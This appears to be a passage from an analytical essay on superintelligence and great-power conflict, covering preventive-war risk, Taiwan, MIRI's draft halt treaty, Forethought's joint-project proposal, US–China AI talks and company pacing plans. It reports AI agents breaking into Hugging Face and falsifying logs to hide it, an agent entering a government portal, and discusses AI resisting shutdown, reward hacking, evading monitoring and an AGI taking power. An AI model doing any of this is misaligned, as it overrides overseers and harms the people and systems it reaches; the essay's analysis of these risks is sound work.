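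The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND study that teaching leaders about powerful AI might make war more likely. But leaders who knew nothing about it would have no reason to agree on safeguards. If they learned about it only in the middle of an intelligence explosion, their belief might jump from 5% to 90% in a few weeks, with no time left to negotiate.

### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

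American leaders talk as if they are in a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration cites foreign competition as a reason not to regulate AI. In September 2026 Trump played down calls for a slowdown. But his government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the race would decide its survival.

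China's position is less clear. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not appear, from what it says and does in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who concludes that people linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative of such a race. Some of them work for technology companies that would benefit from it. Public statements are limited evidence, though, because a government that was racing or planning sabotage would have strong reason to hide it.

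*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will watch American projects closely and probably understand them well. But it notes that influential people in China seem more likely than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. That doubt may be doing more than any deliberate policy to avert a preventive war. It may not last, because each advance in AI makes it harder to maintain.

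If Chinese leaders did change their minds, they might conclude that they were losing. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in large clusters of AI chips, and China about 15%. With a gap that large, China would be less likely to expect to win the race, and so would have less reason to hold back from a preventive war.

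Segal points out that private companies, not governments, do most of the leading AI research. The same American data centres might serve millions of customers and train the next model, so China could not easily sabotage a military project without also attacking a large part of the civilian economy.

### Taiwan

An attack on AI infrastructure could target sites outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American companies design. China claims the island, and the United States might fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

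If China feared American superintelligence, it could slow the technology's development by blockading Taiwan and cutting off the supply of chips, without striking the United States. China would also lose access to Taiwanese chips, but American export controls already keep many of the best ones from it. China might therefore expect to suffer much less from a blockade than from bombing data centres in Texas. That could be a serious miscalculation, because the United States might see the loss of its chip supply as a threat to its survival.

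Taiwan has also become harder to bargain over. If control of the chip factories could decide who builds superintelligence first, any compromise over the island might shift the balance of power sharply, as Finland feared when Stalin demanded its islands. This danger remains even if Fearon is right that AI cannot defeat nuclear deterrence. He lists Taiwan among the disputes in which nuclear powers might compete in taking risks, and he thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack. Building chip factories elsewhere would reduce the risk in the long run, but while they were being built China might feel that it was losing its chance.

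### If the AI ends up in charge

These arguments about preventive war all rest on the assumption that the state that builds a superintelligence will control it, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it might not. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with its own rule, but if it lost control of the superintelligence, the machine could become the ruler instead. This would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, although no government would have chosen it.

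In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Even without hating people, such a system might take resources they need, or resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its goals. People and the AI could then face the same first-strike problem as two hostile states.

This possibility adds to the temptation to attack, because a rival has to fear American failure as well as American success. But it also gives the leader a reason to stop that does not depend on trusting anyone, since its own q could fall to zero. If both governments took the danger seriously, they would have the kind of common enemy that Niebuhr thought the superpowers lacked in 1949.

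Officials might not take the risk of losing control of a superintelligence seriously enough. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, decided that a risk above three in a million would be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control rather than fall behind, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. If two countries each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%.

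## Treaties, joint projects and a world authority for advanced AI

If two governments each fear that the other will win the race to build superintelligence, or lose control of what it builds, both could gain from an agreement made before either succeeds. Proposals range from loose agreements that leave both states as they are and settle only how the winner will behave, to plans that would turn the winning project into a world government.

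### A promise made before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Neither country yet knows which of them the agreement would favour, so they would be negotiating behind what philosophers call a "veil of ignorance". MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should want this deal, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having all of it.

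A guaranteed 20% share and a 20% chance of everything give the same amount on average, so the argument depends on how much a state values a larger share. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that having four times as much is only twice as good. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. The state would prefer even a guaranteed 5% to the gamble. Its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, would accept any guaranteed share above 64%. Both therefore do better with any deal that gives the weaker side between 4% and 36%.

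This way of valuing shares makes sense for wealth, especially if superintelligence makes the world as rich as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. It makes less sense for a government that wants its ideology to prevail everywhere, or that cares mostly about being the most powerful state.

The two sides also have to agree roughly on each side's odds of winning. If the United States thinks it has a 95% chance, it will give up at most about 10% on the same assumptions. If China thinks its own chance is 40%, it will want at least 16%, so they can't make a deal. The two countries may already disagree in this way. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that he would "rather not integrate" for that reason, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official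 quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

A bigger problem is that the winner may not keep its promise to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share. They call it "very challenging" to make such a commitment credible, though they hope AI itself could help. For example, each country might build the agreement into its AI systems, publish the rules those systems follow, and let the other country verify that they follow them. But nobody can yet verify this reliably, and a government able to train its AI systems to share could presumably retrain them not to.

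Even a doubtful promise to share the prize could reduce transition risk. In the earlier example, a state that expected to get nothing after its rival's success would attack if its chance of winning exceeded the cost of war by more than 0.1. If it were sure of getting 20% of the prize afterwards, that threshold would rise to 0.28. If it thought the rival had only an even chance of keeping the promise, the threshold would be 0.19.

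The bargain creates no common government, so it adds no risk of internal war. It would also leave at least one country outside the winner's rule, which gives some protection against a world tyranny. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning within countries. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules to stop a small group from using AI to seize the government, but people who later find themselves close to that power will have reason to oppose the rules.

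### A treaty to halt the race

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) goes much further. Its draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction.

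They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that the treaty has to cover every country, and they want the United States and China to lead it.

Its main limits are on computing power. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

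| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

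These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the maximum to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 that year and can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At full speed, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so someone cheating with one small hidden cluster would make little progress.

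Better training methods could make the limits ineffective, however. Researchers have been cutting the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. After five more years at that rate, a developer could match a model that now takes 10^24 operations with about 4 × 10^21, and would not need anyone's approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better ways of training general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but see no alternative. They think governments could enforce the ban because only about 5,000 people do this research at the top companies. Inspectors would interview researchers, and anyone who reported a violation could get asylum abroad.

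An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the system. The two governments would have to agree on every decision. Together they could overrule the technical staff and amend the treaty for all its members, while other countries could only make suggestions.

This should make the treaty easier for the two strongest states to accept, but it also lets either one veto a surprise inspection of its own laboratories. The Baruch Plan would have removed a similar veto over punishment. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each government's spies to watch the other, and the treaty forbids members to hide their activities from satellites and other remote surveillance.

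### Whether enforcing the halt could mean war

If spies find a secret project, the draft lets any member act on its own. The member should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. It must explain its reasons publicly, take no territory and stop once the danger is over. All members agree not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules. The rules also apply to countries that never joined or have left.

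The draft cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran is not a great power and had no nuclear weapons. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, and no authority could hold that state to its promise not to retaliate. The accused government would probably deny the charge, and the council could not rule against it unless it voted against itself. Enforcement against either of the two strongest states could therefore mean war. Against those states, the treaty would depend on the threat of sabotage to deter violations, and would add a legal justification for it.

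Deterrence with a treaty would still be safer than the same deterrence without one. Governments would know which activities could bring an attack, inspectors would know where most of the chips were, and an accused state would have five days to explain itself. That should prevent some attacks based on bad intelligence. The treaty would help less if a state openly broke it, because the chips would still exist and the state could start training at once. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which countries dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services they already use.

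They also suggest ways to enforce the treaty without bombs. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. These ideas come closest to binding a great power without force. But a state could use such a switch at the start of an unrelated war over, say, Taiwan, and each side might want to use its switch before the other did. The switches would then give an advantage to whoever struck first, which makes crises more dangerous.

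As drafted, the treaty would bind every country except the two that matter most, so it would not quite create a world polity even in its own field. It would add little risk of internal war because members would keep their governments and armies.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave it under the control of between one and ten people. That is a strong reply if the halt works. But the halt might last for decades, during which two governments would supervise the world's large data centres and other countries would have no vote.

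The draft may also be getting out of date. It puts its main limits on training and lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that if developers had already built a system that could do much of the work of AI research, the treaty would need more intrusive controls on how that system was used. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. His proposal suggests such systems are close, if they do not already exist.

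### A joint project that turns into a government

Other proposals are about who should control AGI, on the assumption that someone will build it. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it.

The argument assumes that the builders can make an AGI follow instructions. They must then decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board, at least when the written rules are unclear or need changing. If an intelligence explosion occurs, the board will control machines that might be able to do nearly all the world's work, build an army very quickly and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The board could give this power away, for example by releasing its models to everyone, but nobody could force it to.

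The chance that an AI project ends up ruling the world depends on how fast and how long the AI keeps improving, how little outside help the project needs, and who runs it. A company is least likely to end up ruling the world because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A single government would face opposition only from other governments, which might threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got a copy of the AI. A group of governments would be even harder to stop because it would be stronger, would have fewer rivals and could include the whole chip supply chain.

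A joint project is therefore more likely than a company to become a world government. Forethought still prefers a joint project, because it thinks a company that gained this power would probably leave it with its chief executive or largest shareholders. If several governments share control and one becomes authoritarian, the others can resist. The note calls its conclusions weakly held and does not claim they are right all things considered.

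Forethought wants a coalition of democracies, rather than all countries, to control the project. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and fears that pressing for one might lead the Americans to go ahead alone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

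Its most doubtful argument compares how much each step multiplies the number of people represented. Replacing one ruler with a hundred million voters multiplies it by a hundred million, while going from the coalition's voters to all eight billion people multiplies it by only about ten. By this measure, most of the benefit comes from the first step. But the same measure makes going from one ruler to a committee of ten as large a gain as including more than seven billion additional people, and those people would probably not accept that comparison.

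### Votes and an expiry date

Forethought would set each coalition country's share of the votes roughly in proportion to its population and then freeze it. If votes kept changing with population, a country could win control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. If every country had one vote, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that the frozen shares might become very unfair as populations changed.

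Suppose the United States had 45% of the votes and five partners had 11% each. The United States would need one partner to pass anything, and the five partners together could outvote it. With 51%, it could pass anything without a partner. The American share therefore has to be large enough to persuade the United States to join but too small to let it decide alone.

Votes also matter only if the losing side obeys them. If most of the data centres were in the United States, an American president who lost an important vote could send troops to seize them. The other members might fight back, starting a war within the coalition over control of the AI, or might be too weak to try. A coalition could reduce this danger by spreading the data centres across several countries and requiring more than one government to approve any change to the AI.

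The coalition's rules would last for a limited number of years, after which the members would have to negotiate new ones. Forethought models this on Intelsat, an international communications satellite organisation that began in 1964 under temporary rules. This is sensible, because people will know far more about governing a world with superintelligence once they have one to advise them. But Intelsat could not have disarmed anyone who wanted to renegotiate. A majority that controlled a superintelligence could make its rule permanent, as Caesar tried to do in Rome.

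### What outsiders might do

Forethought admits that the prospect of a world government would make countries outside the project more likely to take drastic action, such as stealing the AI, cutting corners on safety to catch up, or attacking the project. It proposes giving these countries a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty.

China would almost certainly be one of these outsiders, as Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project. Chinese leaders would therefore have to trust a promise from a coalition that included their main rival, excluded them and expected to gain the ability to disarm them. This is the advance bargain on worse terms, because everyone would already know which side was likely to win. If the coalition did intend to leave China alone, it would fall well short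 of a world government.

The proposal thus does more to prevent tyranny than war. Several democracies sharing control of a superintelligence would probably govern better than a single ruler. But while they were building it, China would have a strong reason to stop them, and adding members would make the coalition look more threatening as well as harder to defeat.

### A government founded by the machine

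Forethought assumes that people will stay in control of the AGI, whereas Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, expects the AGI to form the government itself. He thinks the first AGI will probably get far enough ahead to stop any others from emerging. On this view, negotiations between states matter much less than the attitude the AGI develops toward people.

Straus doubts that an AGI will keep any rules its makers give it once it can reprogram itself. He would rather preserve a way to argue with it, and he hopes to persuade it that hearing a variety of human voices would help it notice its own mistakes. He doesn't expect democracy, since he thinks equal votes would seem absurd when humans and the AGI are so unequal. He prefers a federation in which the AGI deals with serious threats and leaves people to run most of their own affairs. In one version he describes, a council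 of people with enhanced brains would run the human side.

He also argues that feudal kings and leagues of states could punish a powerful lord or a member state only by fighting a war against them, whereas modern governments keep order mostly by arresting individuals. An AGI that could watch everyone might keep order this way worldwide, stopping a dangerous person or experiment without going to war with a country. This would avoid the halt treaty's difficulty with great powers, but only if no government still had an army that could keep the AGI's police out.

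Because of the same surveillance, Straus thinks the result could be a libertarian paradise or a totalitarian nightmare, "or both", but he gives little reason to expect the paradise. His claim that one AGI would be far ahead of all others is also doubtful. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only six or seven months behind the American ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, although a very fast intelligence explosion could make even that gap decisive.

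### Political opposition

The American government has opposed any world authority for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later, after meeting President Xi, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

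The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir, objects more fundamentally. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, which the Washington Post reported from recordings, he connected a one-world state with the Antichrist, the false ruler of Christian prophecy. He argued that the Antichrist would come to power by constantly warning of catastrophe and promising peace and safety, and would use people's fear of technology to stop science. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, as the kind of person he meant.

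Without the theology, Thiel's argument is close to Caplan's warning that unification could be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent. Governments do often gain lasting powers in emergencies. But the argument doesn't show that a treaty on chips would grow into a world state. Treaties have restricted nuclear weapons for more than half a century without any country losing its independence. Tyranny might also arise without a treaty, if one company or government won the AI race alone.

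### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

The United States and China made more progress in September 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House announcement left out when the channel would open, which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

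Recent accidents show why a channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful. VOA reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might think it was under attack, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about.

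Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI technology and China had threatened to respond. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

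Such talks can make accidental war less likely, and they carry no risk of tyranny. But they are far from a world polity, because neither government can use them to make the other do anything. Even a treaty like MIRI's seems remote. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

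### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own international body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists members from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States is not among them.

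The World AI Cooperation Organization has modest stated aims, although its name may suggest a world authority. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent organisation that will promote cooperation and help to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its summary of the agreement includes no power to inspect laboratories, limit the training of AI models or punish members. Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

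The organisation does give a voice to countries that MIRI's council and Forethought's coalition would mostly leave out. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in Shanghai that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. But an authority would most need to control the few countries and companies with the most advanced AI. If the United States organised its allies into a separate body, two rival blocs might form, each with its own rules, and that could make unity harder.

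### Limits proposed by the companies

AI companies have made the most detailed recent proposals for slowing the AI race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure of AI progress. Before developers teach a model to be a useful assistant, they train it to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model that narrows the next word down to ten equally likely choices has a perplexity of ten, and a better model has a lower one. Companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can monitor their models well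 enough.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had paused its most advanced training in September, and they cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common rules.

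Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that this one misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, can make a model much more capable without changing how well the underlying model predicts text. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, illustrate the problem. The table uses loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better.

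| Model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It might also have pushed companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can train a model to earn rewards in ways its developers did not intend. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

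These limits would bind only the companies that chose to accept them, and a company could drop them if it fell behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei therefore wants legislation. Diario TI reports that his plan would let regulators block the training or release of dangerous models, and that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Such a law could restrain every company in the United States, but it would be one state governing its own territory. It might still make a preventive war less likely, because slower American progress would give Chinese leaders less reason to fear a sudden loss of power.

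Analysts disagree about whether this would be enough without China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the two countries probably need a deal. He mentions MIRI's treaty as one possibility. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down alone and still stay ahead, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Without this, they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven, so when American companies hold a model back, Chinese progress slows too. On these figures, the United States could probably keep its lead without a treaty through delays of two or three months, like the ones Amodei proposes, but not if it stopped for years while China continued.
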